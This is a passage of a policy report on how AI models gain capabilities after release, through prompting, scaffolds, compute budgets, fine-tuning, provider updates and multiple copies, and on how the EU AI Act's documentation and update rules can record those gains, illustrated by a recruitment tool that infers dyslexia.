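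Stronger models also build better scaffolds for older ones. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), AI models built scaffolds for a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. Scaffolds built by stronger models improved its accuracy more than those it built for itself. A provider's old model may therefore gain an ability as soon as another company releases a new model.

Whoever builds the product usually chooses the scaffold. OpenAI knew about the two settings because it already used them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, so in that case the outside tester knew less. When another firm uses its own scaffold, the provider receives the requests but doesn't see the software that produced them or how the replies are used.

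### More computing power and more attempts

Evaluators usually stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens, so a failure may mean only that the budget ran out. *More compute, more capability* reports results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In the institute's cybersecurity tasks and a set of software tasks, the tokens an agent needed rose with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour's work took millions, and a week's work took billions. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. About 8% of the institute's cybersecurity tasks were solved only after the budget reached 10 million tokens. When the institute raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the longest task the leading models could complete in four out of five tries rose from roughly 2 hours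 to 14.

The gain depends heavily on the task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared typical published budgets with much larger ones:

- On FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, ten times the tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average, although from only 12 problems and with wide variation between models.
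- On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, going from 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points.
- On SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software repairs, nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points.
- On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, going from 16,000 tokens to 10 million also added 0.3 points.

These results somewhat overstate the models' performance, because a model could submit up to 999 answers per run and needed only one to be correct. When McFadyen and her co-authors counted only the first or the last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks, so someone who has to rely on a single reply will see less of the gain. They also found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets. A developer that keeps the same cap from one release to the next may therefore understate each new model's capabilities by more than the last.

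A model's published score depends partly on the limits set for the test. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports a test of five models on 68 of Paul Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them. Each model had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write a proof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then gave the same version of Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and various agent setups, and its total rose to five.

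The weights did not change between the two figures, but the budget, the scaffold and the number of attempts all did, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The costs strongly suggest that the larger budget mattered. Every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost between $363 and $1,384, above the original $300 limit. Astra solved the other two problems in all ten attempts, always for less than $300. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official test.

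Most of the remaining 63 problems had two to five attempts each. By the formula for failed trials given earlier, five failures in a row are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45%. Others have since solved more of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs, but that count includes solutions from anyone, so it does not measure Astra's performance.

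Whoever pays for a model's runs controls this way of gaining capabilities. A provider that hosts its own model can limit the length of a run and see which customers spend heavily, but heavy spending shows only that a customer is trying hard.

### Fine-tuning by the provider, a customer or anyone

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents can fine-tune open models that have had only their initial training. It reports that these base models scored 1.5% on function calling (writing commands that other software can execute), and 75.9% after Claude Opus 4.6 had trained them. On GPQA, however, almost all the trained models stayed below the 25% that guessing would give.

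In these experiments, fine-tuning taught a practical skill much more readily than it taught hard science. But a model needs function calling to use tools, so fine-tuning can also let the model benefit from scaffolds that would have done nothing before.

What the provider learns depends on where the training happens. If the provider does the training, it knows what it changed. A customer who fine-tunes through the provider's service has to upload the training examples, so the provider has the data and the new weights and could test them. With thousands of customers, it would need to automate the tests. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it privately, and the provider may find out only if they publish the result.

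### The provider's own updates

A provider can change more than a model's weights. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides the changes into layers. The model layer consists of the weights, which a provider may train further or compress. The system layer includes the system prompt (instructions the model receives before the user's message), safety filters, the available tools, the amount of computation allowed for each answer, and routing, which decides which model handles a request. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and the interface it sells to other firms.

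Several of these changes apply the routes already described to every user at once. When a provider adds a web browser or doubles the default thinking time, millions of people get a new scaffold or more inference compute. Loosening a filter adds nothing to the model, but it gives users access to something the model could already do.

A provider may also change the model behind a service without changing the service's name. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has offered a model called deepseek-chat continuously since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall found that several versions have been served under that name. Whether outsiders can match the version being served to a published evaluation is a separate problem.

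Two versions of a model under one name can score differently on the same test, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did on The Last Ones. This test from the UK's AISI simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, completed it in 6 of 10. Both evaluations allowed up to 100 million tokens per run.

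Ten runs is a small sample. If a model succeeds 45% of the time, two sets of ten runs will differ by three or more successes in about a quarter of cases. Chance is a less likely explanation given the results of a second simulation, which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 runs and the older one had never completed. AISI concludes that notable jumps in capability do not always require a new model release.

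Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains, however, that the early checkpoint was internal, and that Anthropic gave the stronger April version to the participants in Project Glasswing, its restricted release. The weights therefore seem to have changed between a test and the release, not while customers were using the model. Some people concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5 because they had looked at results for the early version. A customer who relied on the April test would have underestimated the model in the same way.

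The provider controls all these changes and knows when it makes them, but it may not know how they affect capabilities unless it repeats its tests. A later section covers when the law requires the provider to reopen the technical file.

### Many copies working together

Repeated attempts are independent of one another, but copies of a model can also divide a task, share partial results and check each other's work. Davidson and colleagues credit a scaffold of this kind with a gain of more than 10 on a programming test, at about 80 times the cost per use.

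More recent evidence is less encouraging for teams of agents. Brilliantov and colleagues tested several arrangements of one open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on 14 machine-learning tasks. A single agent did well enough to win a medal in the original human competitions 55.7% of the time. When it could delegate work to assistants, the figure was 45.2%, and for three agents working side by side it was 52.4%. Three agents that could also message each other did worst, at 33.3%, and this gap is too wide to put down to chance.

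Judged by the best answer submitted, the three separate agents did slightly better than the single agent, but they failed to recognise which answer was best. Extra copies are therefore most useful where answers are easy to check, such as a password that either opens an account or does not. McFadyen and her co-authors likewise found that spreading a budget over parallel attempts worked best on questions that a model can answer without a lasting workspace, and worst on tasks where each step builds on earlier ones.

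Users, or the firms that build on a model, decide how many copies to run. The provider of a hosted model receives separate sessions, and if these come from different accounts, it may not realise that they belong to one effort.

### Changes that a file about the weights would miss

A technical file that describes only the weights would stay correct while the model gained capabilities through four of the six routes. It would also stay correct if the gains came from provider updates that affected only the software around the model.

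| Route | What changes | Who controls it | Would the provider know? | Are the weights untouched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better prompts and methods | The text the model receives | Users | It can see conversations on its own service, but often not whether the answers are right | Yes |
| Scaffolds and tools | The software around the model | Firms that build on the model, users, or the provider | Yes for its own software, rarely for anyone else's | Yes |
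| More computing power or attempts | The budget for each task | Whoever pays, within the provider's limits | It sees the spending on its own service, but not what the spending achieved | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The provider, its customers or, for open weights, anyone | Yes on its own service, no if someone trains a downloaded copy | No |
| The provider's updates | Weights, system prompt, filters, tools or routing | The provider | It knows of the change, but not of the effect unless it tests again | Only if it leaves the model itself alone |
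| Many copies together | The number of copies and how they share work | Users and firms that build on the model | It sees the sessions, but perhaps not that they are connected | Yes |

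## What the EU files can record about capabilities

Three annexes to the AI Act set the minimum contents of its files: Annex IV for high-risk systems, Annex XI for general-purpose models, and Annex XII for the information that a model's provider gives to firms that build on it. None has a heading for abilities discovered after release. The provider of a high-risk system can usually record such an ability if it affects the system's intended job. The provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has almost nowhere to record one, even though the Act requires that provider to explain the model's capabilities to others.

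### The file on a high-risk system

The European Commission's *Annex IV* has nine points, from a general description of the system to the plan for monitoring it after release. Point 3 seems the obvious place to record a newly found ability, because it covers the system's "capabilities and limitations in performance", including its accuracy for particular groups of people and the overall accuracy the provider expects "in relation to its intended purpose".

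The Act defines performance in terms of a system's intended purpose, so for the recruitment tool this phrase covers only the ranking of applicants. A provider could read it as covering everything the system can do, but is unlikely to, because nobody could finish such a list for a product with a language model inside, and the rest of the point repeatedly refers to the intended purpose.

Point 3 also covers foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk to health, safety and fundamental rights, including discrimination. Many newly discovered capabilities fit better here. If a model that ranks job applicants detects dyslexia and marks the applicant down, the ranking has an unintended and discriminatory outcome. Before release, the provider could argue that nobody foresaw this. It can no longer argue that once a recruiter has reported the problem, and it has to keep the file up to date.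 An ability that never affects the ranking is harder to place because it is not clearly an outcome of the intended use. It may still matter to an applicant if a prospective employer asks the tool about her health.

Three other points deal with time and change:

- Point 2(f) covers "pre-determined changes" to the system and its performance, with the technical measures that will keep it compliant. A software company that expects to move its tool to each new version of the underlying model can describe the move and the tests it will run. It has to know about the change beforehand, which rules out a surprise.
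- Point 6 covers "relevant changes made by the provider to the system through its lifecycle". If a recruiter finds a prompt that brings out a new ability, the provider has changed nothing, and point 6 does not apply.
- Point 9 covers the arrangements for evaluating the system after release, including the post-market monitoring plan.

Point 6 also fits badly when someone other than the provider makes the change. A recruitment tool that calls its model by a name like deepseek-chat, which has referred to several versions, may behave differently after a switch even though the tool's provider has done nothing. A strict inspector might answer that the provider chose to rely on a name that can point to a new model at any time. A careful provider can avoid this argument by naming the exact model snapshot under point 1 of Annex IV, which covers the versions of relevant software and any requirements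 for updating them. A switch would then make the entry visibly wrong.

Point 6 therefore covers the ways a released model can gain abilities that are under the control of the tool's own provider, such as a new scaffold, a larger token budget or the provider's own fine-tuning.

Point 9 is more about how a provider learns of an ability than where it records it. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, a law firm's copy of the rule on monitoring, has providers "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data from deployers and other sources throughout a system's lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Recital 155*, the aim is to let providers learn from use and correct faults in time, and the analysis should include interaction with other AI systems where relevant. But the data are again about "performance", and point 9 requires the plan in the technical file but doesn't mention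 the findings. A provider could follow its plan, hear about the dyslexia from three employers, and keep their messages in a separate monitoring record. The finding would enter the technical file only if someone added it under point 3.

The plan's contents are not yet settled. The European Union's Digital Omnibus gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on the plan, with a template. The template could include an entry for abilities that deployers report and the provider did not test for, which would close much of the gap. The Commission can also amend Annex IV without new legislation, because Article 11, in the European Commission's consolidated text, allows it to do so as the technology develops. The Omnibus left Annex IV unchanged, but it instructs the Commission to write the simplified form for smaller firms. Many makers of recruitment tools are small, so the wording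 of that form may matter as much as the annex.

### The file on a general-purpose model

Article 53, in the European Commission's text, requires a model's technical file to include evaluation results. Annex XI, which Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces, sets out the file's minimum contents in two sections. Section 1 applies to every provider that has to keep a file. It lists the tasks the model is meant for, the systems it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the kinds of input and output, the licence, the design choices, the training data, the computing power and the energy used. It does not list test results. Section 2 does, but it applies only to models with systemic risk.

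A provider of an ordinary model will therefore include evaluation results if it works from the article, but may leave them out if it works down the list in Section 1. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice follows the list. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, Oliver and Bommasani, who chaired the chapter's working group, present the Model Documentation Form, a questionnaire that gathers in one place what signatories must document about a model. Signatories may fill in the form or record the same information in another way.

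The form is detailed. It has suggested lengths for many answers, such as 20 words on the architecture and 200 on the intended uses, and it marks which readers each answer is for. This selection of entries gives an idea of the division:

| Entry in the form | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and the versions covered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
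| Intended or restricted uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Systems the model should or should not go into | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | As a range | As a range |
| Computing power used in training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Methods for detecting bias in the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software needed to use the model | No | No | Yes |
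| Capabilities, limitations or test results | No such entry | No such entry | No such entry |

The part of the form on testing data comes closest to the missing entry. There the provider describes where the data came from and how much there was, but the form has no place for the model's score on those data. The company that builds the recruitment tool would also have good reason to ask how the model's provider looked for bias, but the row on bias is not in the part of the form the company receives.

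Firms that build on the model should receive the documentation meant for them without asking. Authorities receive theirs only on request, and the AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and ask only for what is strictly necessary. A national authority inspecting a high-risk tool can ask the AI Office to obtain information about the model inside it.

The form carries a date and a version number, and signatories must keep every earlier version of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. An inspector in 2033 could therefore compare what a provider wrote in 2026 with what it wrote in 2029. A version that the provider replaces in the ninth year is kept for only one more. Signatories also promise to update the documentation when the information in it changes, but a newly found ability doesn't trigger an update if no entry mentioned abilities.

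The technical file for a model with systemic risk has to cover more. Under Section 2 of Annex XI, the provider describes its evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. It also describes its adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), any fine-tuning and, where applicable, how the software components around the model fit together. In the Code, a measure in the separate Safety and Security chapter covers these items. Section 2 is the only place in the model annexes where a later test result clearly belongs. The description of the components also lets a provider record which scaffold it used, which could have made GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 much easier to compare. A user's report of a new capability counts as an evaluation result only after the provider has reproduced it.

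### What a firm that builds on the model receives

Article 53 requires separate documentation for downstream providers. It must give them a good understanding of the model, enable them to meet their own duties, and contain at least the items in the European Commission's *Annex XII*. Those items are largely the plain facts from Annex XI, plus some practical details such as the maximum input size and how the model interacts with other software. They don't include capabilities or test results either.

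A provider must meet both conditions, so one that has supplied every item in Annex XII can still fail to give a good understanding of its model. The general duty to give that understanding is therefore the strongest legal basis for disclosing a newly discovered ability of an ordinary model. For example, if a model can infer people's health from their prose, a maker of recruitment software does not understand the model well until it learns of that ability.

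Under the Code, providers give downstream firms the form's contents automatically, and any further information the firms need to understand capabilities and limitations "upon a request". The provider has 14 days to answer, except in exceptional circumstances. This works for a company that already suspects something, but one that has never thought of dyslexia will not ask. The Code does not clearly require the provider to volunteer the information, although Article 53 itself requires it to keep its documentation up to date and make it available.

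The European Commission's *Article 25* requires a written agreement between the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers, which may be more useful than either annex. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the rule as covering any third party that supplies a system, tool, service, component or process for use in a high-risk system. The firms can include any terms they like, such as a promise to report, within a fixed number of days, any new ability that bears on recruitment. The Omnibus made breaches of this article punishable by fines. It did not specify what an agreement must contain about newly discovered abilities, so a software company with little bargaining power may get the provider's standard terms.

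Fine-tuning can also leave a gap in the documentation. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model heavily enough becomes the provider of a new model and must document its modification. If the change is smaller, the firm does not become a provider, and the law firm Orrick points out in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines settle who is then responsible for the modified model's compliance. Orrick concludes that the Act's transparency aims can arguably fail because nobody in the chain updates the model documentation. This gap matters because a light fine-tune can bring out a skill that the original model barely showed.

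### Models under an open licence

Providers of open models below the systemic-risk class are exempt from both sets of documentation. They still have to write a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, but neither covers the model's capabilities.

For an open model below that class, the Act requires no document in which anyone could record a new capability. The developer may have written a model card voluntarily. Outsiders can run their own tests on the published weights, which partly makes up for the missing document, and they may well find the capability before the developer does. Their findings may appear in a forum post or a paper, but there is no official record to correct.

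The rule on written agreements exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools and components, but the Omnibus expressly excludes general-purpose models from this exemption. A developer who puts a model online for anyone to download may therefore be exempt from the technical file but still owe an agreement to each maker who uses it in a high-risk system. It is unclear how this will work in practice, since the developer may not know who those makers are.

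### What the recitals accept

*Recital 111* of the Act states that a model's full range of capabilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market", or when deployers interact with it. This suggests that a full account may not be possible at release. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they don't create duties.

The context weakens the admission further, because Recital 111 is about deciding which models count as models with systemic risk. It uses the computing power spent on training as a rough sign of capability and counts only work done before deployment, so gains from a later scaffold or a larger token budget would not raise the number. The recital then lets the Commission designate a model individually, on criteria that include its number of users, its autonomy and the tools it can reach. The drafters therefore recognised that late discovery may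 require moving a model into the stricter class, but they did not address what it means for the contents of the file.

The European Commission's *Recital 114* comes closer to what a continuously updated record would need. Providers of models with systemic risk should "continuously assess and mitigate systemic risks", for instance through post-market monitoring and suitable measures throughout the model's lifecycle. They should still evaluate the model "in particular" before its first release. The recital covers only the most capable models and their systemic risks. An ability to spot dyslexia in cover letters would probably fall outside it, unless the model did this in recruitment across much of the economy.

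### A recruitment tool that can infer health

Suppose the software company launches its recruitment tool in January 2028, after the high-risk duties have begun to apply. In June a recruiter notices that the model's comments on applicants sometimes hint at dyslexia, and she knows that two of the hints are right. Neither the company nor the model's provider has changed anything since the launch.

How much the model's skill with dyslexia matters depends on what the model does inside the tool. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on guiding questions for firms that must show such a tool complies with the Act. Their paper, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, divides screening into five stages: extracting facts from CVs and job descriptions, encoding them as numbers, scoring applicants, drawing up a shortlist, and a final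 decision made by people. The model's skill with dyslexia can hardly affect anyone's rank if the model only copies job titles and dates into a table, but it can if the model reads the whole letter and suggests a score.

The software company can find out with a paired test. It makes two copies of each of 200 cover letters, one with spelling errors typical of dyslexia and one with the same number of ordinary typing slips. The second copy is the control, because the tool may mark down any misspelling. If the dyslexic version ranks lower in about 100 of the 200 pairs, the test shows no sign that dyslexia affects the ranking. If it ranks lower in 130, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the tool is probably reacting to something other than the number of errors.

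In the second case, several entries should change:

| Document | Entry | What to write | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical file on the tool | Point 3 of Annex IV | The unintended outcome, the discrimination risk and the people affected | Software company |
| Technical file on the tool | Point 2(g) | The paired test, in a dated and signed report | Software company |
| Technical file on the tool | Point 5 | How the risk management system deals with the new risk | Software company |
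| Technical file on the tool | Point 6 | The correction, such as a step that fixes spelling before the model reads a letter | Software company, once it has made the change |
| Instructions for use | Annex IV, point 1(h) | A warning to recruiters | Software company |
| Documentation for firms that build on the model | The general duty in Article 53 | The ability, and the conditions under which it appears | Model's provider |
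| Model Documentation Form | Intended or restricted uses | A restriction, if the provider decides on one | Model's provider |
| Technical file on the model | Section 2 of Annex XI | The result of the provider's own test | Model's provider, if the model has systemic risk |

The company's earlier report on 100 cover letters can stay where it is, because it claimed nothing beyond its own test conditions.

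If the paired test finds no effect on the ranking, there is less reason to change point 3. The company should still file the report under point 2(g), which includes tests for potentially discriminatory impacts, because the next version of the model may behave differently and someone will want the earlier figure for comparison.

The form may not record an emergent capability. Under "intended uses", a provider may describe either the uses it intends or the ones it restricts. If it listed only intended uses, such as translation and drafting, it has no restriction to extend to inferences about strangers' health. The form can then remain accurate even while the model makes those inferences.

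Recruiters' observations also have to reach the software company. Article 72 provides for this in principle by naming deployers as a source of monitoring data. The company has the duty to collect the data, so it needs to give recruiters a simple way to report oddities, and recruiters need some reason to think that a correct guess about dyslexia is worth reporting.

Article 53 and the annexes do not require the software company to report anything to the model's provider, because they deal with information the provider gives the company. The written agreement exists to help the company comply, so the firms would have to add a clause requiring the company to report to the provider. This is a weakness because the company that finds the ability may be the only one able to notice it, and only the model's provider can tell everyone else who uses the model. The company also has a reason to stay quiet,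 as it may not want competitors to hear that its product discriminated.

Once the provider knows about a capability, its duty under Article 53 suggests that it should tell every firm that builds on the model. Makers of insurance or credit software would want this information as much as makers of recruitment tools would. Under the Code, however, the provider might wait until they ask. Punzi and colleagues expect such information gaps to make it harder to collect evidence of compliance, and they note that the firm that built the finished high-risk system is responsible for it. That firm could therefore be answerable for a tool whose most troubling ability its supplier knows about and it does not.

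Applicants receive none of the documents in the table. Inspectors can obtain the files only by asking, and they may not know then that there is anything to look for.

### When the duties apply

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The article on fines for model providers took effect a year later, as shown in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated law.

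| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Documentation duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
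| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems meant for public authorities |

The recruitment tool does not currently need a technical file under the Act. It also doesn't need a written agreement with the model's provider, because that rule is in the postponed part. The model inside the tool may have a file, if it is recent enough and not exempt. A capability discovered today can therefore be recorded only in the model's file, if there is one, and that file is less detailed than the tool's would be.

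The postponement may have a longer effect on tools already in use. Under the amended Article 111, except for systems for public authorities, a high-risk system that was on the market before the duties start falls under them only if its design changes significantly from that date on. A private employer could buy the recruitment tool in November 2027 and use it for years with no technical file required. Discovering that the model can infer applicants' health would not bring the tool under the duties, because its design would not have changed.

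## When a change obliges the provider to update the file

EU law requires providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to keep their files up to date, so a provider has to correct any entry that has become wrong, however small the change. After a larger change, the provider may also have to assess the whole product again or rewrite its safety report, and a firm that modifies someone else's model may become a provider itself. Each of these consequences has its own test, and most of the tests depend on the provider's judgement of how much the change matters.

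### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the AI Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and documentation. The provider of a recruitment tool does this check itself. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines what happens when the system changes later. Under Article 3(23), a change after release is a substantial modification if both of these statements are true:

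1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The Act then treats the result as a new system, and Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment.

The definition doesn't specify how much compliance has to change before it counts as "affected". Read literally, a change that makes the tool fairer also affects compliance. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this. Until they appear, the nearest guidance is the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules. In CERRE's summary of it, a change is substantial if it takes the product outside the original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk, and so calls for new protective measures.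 Software updates count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. The Blue Guide also lets the provider reassess a changed product without repeating tests on anything the change didn't affect.

CERRE works through the case of a retailer that has bought a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Together these changes are likely to be a substantial modification, and the retailer would become the provider because it made them. CERRE finds smaller changes harder to classify:

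- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies without altering it.
- The retailer retrains the model on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- The retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, and the tool's accuracy changes significantly.

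Replacing the model matters most for emergent capabilities, because a newer model can bring abilities that nobody has tested inside the tool.

All these cases are simpler if the provider planned for them, since a planned change falls outside the definition of a substantial modification. Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system do not count if the provider determined them in advance, documented them in the technical file under point 2(f) of Annex IV, and kept them within the limits of the risk assessment. A provider can therefore choose how much future change to cover. A broad initial assessment takes more work, but it spares the provider and its customers later reassessments.

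The definition compares a changed system with the one that the provider assessed, so it does not suit a general chat assistant, which has never been assessed in this way. Under a different rule in the Act, a firm that gives such an assistant a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. CERRE describes some awkward cases for this rule. In one, recruiters rank applicants by hand but ask the assistant to summarise the CVs, and it is unclear whether that is enough for the rule to apply. In another, the assistant's provider adds planning and tool use, and the assistant might then take part in recruitment without anyone deciding to use it for that, although the rule depends on somebody having changed its purpose.

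### One model, one lifecycle, and the one-third test

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the AI Act's rules on these models. They do not bind providers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities, and includes any further development by the provider, before or after release. The Commission chose this broad reading because techniques such as merging the weights of several versions make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins. A provider that fine-tunes its model for a year after release still has one model and one set of documentation, which it has to keep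 up to date.

This spares providers from starting a new file for every version, but it also means that the only change they can make that requires a new file is a new large pre-training run. The guidelines also do not specify when documentation is out of date. The Code of Practice's documentation form has no entry for capabilities, so a provider could greatly extend what its model can do without making any entry wrong.

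A provider has to watch how much computation goes into training its model, because the Act presumes that a model belongs to the systemic-risk class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual calculations that computers perform). Providers below that threshold should track the total throughout the model's lifecycle and notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. If a provider has persuaded the Commission that a model above the threshold doesn't belong in the class, it must notify the Commission again when the facts behind that decision change substantially. A newly discovered ability could be such a change, because the provider's arguments will usually have included the model's capabilities.

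Other firms that modify a model face a different test. According to the guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission compares the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model, C. The threshold depends on what the modifier knows:

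- If the modifier knows C or can estimate it, the threshold is C/3.
- If it can do neither and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24.
- If it can do neither and the original model is an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22.

The fallback figures can be much stricter than C/3. If an ordinary model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a firm that knows this could use up to 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP on fine-tuning without becoming a provider. A firm that doesn't know the figure and cannot estimate it has a limit fifty times lower, so a fine-tune of 5 × 10^22 FLOP, 1% of the original compute, would exceed it. A firm could realistically be in this position, because the Code's form is used to report training compute to the authorities but not to firms that build on the model.

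The Commission made the threshold relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A fixed threshold would cover small changes to large models and miss big changes to small ones. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its modification, including the new training data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the modifier takes on all the duties that apply to such models because, according to the Commission, the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so large a modification will change the risk.

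Compute is a poor guide to how much a fine-tune changes a model's abilities. The fine-tuning behind InstructGPT and Toolformer brought large gains on some tasks with less than a hundredth of the compute that the threshold requires. A regulator could still argue that such a fine-tune makes a significant difference to capabilities, since the one-third figure is only an indication. But the European Commission's FAQ presents it as the deciding test and adds that most fine-tuning will not meet it. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, says that "significant change" lacks specificity and advises firms to consider carefully which side of the line their work falls on. The Commission accepts that few modifications meet the threshold today but expects more to do so as firms spend more on fine-tuning.

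It can also be unclear who counts as the modifier. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's service, the guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, in which control over the weights may be an important factor. If the provider keeps the weights, the customer's version might be part of the provider's model lifecycle, and the provider's file would then have to cover it.

### The Code's triggers for models with systemic risk

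The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed rules of any EU text on what a provider must do when a model changes. It applies only to models with systemic risk, and only to providers that sign it. It covers two documents, a Framework that describes how a company manages systemic risk across its models and a Model Report that explains why the risks of a particular model are acceptable.

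Measure 1.2 requires signatories to run lighter evaluations throughout a model's lifecycle, at trigger points that they choose and justify in the Framework. The measure suggests defining these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or "affordances", such as the tools a model can reach. The tests can be automated and need not meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations. If their results or user reports give cause for concern, the provider has to investigate further or carry out the full risk assessment. The measure's value therefore depends on the chosen points, since a provider that tests after every 10% increase in training compute may learn nothing about the effects of giving the model a new tool.

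Measure 1.3 requires a signatory to assess its Framework every twelve months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or its own adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Such grounds exist, for example, when a model "has developed or is likely to develop materially changed capabilities". The assessment examines the company's procedures and whether it follows them, but does not require new tests of each model.

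Measure 7.6 covers the Model Report. Before release, the provider must justify in the report why the risks are acceptable and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The measure gives five examples:

1. One of the conditions that the provider listed has come about.
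2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or affordances have changed or will change materially, for example through further training, new tools or more inference compute.
3. The model's use, or the way firms build it into systems, has changed or will change materially.
4. The model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or a near miss.
5. New developments suggest that the risk assessment is materially inaccurate, for instance because evaluation methods have improved.

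The wording about inaccurate assessments makes this the only EU trigger that clearly covers a capability discovered without any change to the model. If users find a prompting method that draws out more capability than the provider's tests did, those tests may have understated the risk, and the provider has to reconsider its report. But this applies only if the discovery undermines the case that the systemic risk is acceptable. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others, including risks to fundamental rights, but an ability to infer dyslexia from cover letters would hardly undermine the case by itself.

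| Event | What the provider must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| It plans a change to the model that triggers an update | Complete the full risk assessment and update the report | Before the change reaches the market |
| It becomes aware of other grounds for an update | The same | Within a "reasonable" time |
| The model is among its most capable on the market | Give the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months, with exceptions |
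| It has approved an update internally | Give the AI Office access to the update | Within five business days |

The five-day period starts only when the provider has approved the update, so time spent on internal review doesn't count toward it. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may deliver the report up to 15 business days late, as long as it submits an interim version without delay. Every update must include a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

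A provider can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances have not changed since the last report, if the provider will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider has identified. The first exception makes the regular update less likely to catch late discoveries. When users find a new method, the model itself has not changed, so a provider could claim the exception. The provider would still have to update the report if the method undermined its reasoning on risk.

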